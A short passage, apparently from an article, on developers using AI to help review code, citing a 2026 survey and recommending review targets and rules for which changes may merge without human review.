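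Developers also use AI to cope with the amount of code they have to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of survey respondents used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. The results do not suggest that this removes the difficulty. An AI reviewer can catch mistakes that a tired person would miss, but if it resembles the AI that wrote the code, the two may make some of the same mistakes, as two dosing systems can.

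He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, and to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. The company in their study measured success by the number of pull requests it merged. That number would have doubled whether reviewers read the code or only clicked "approve".
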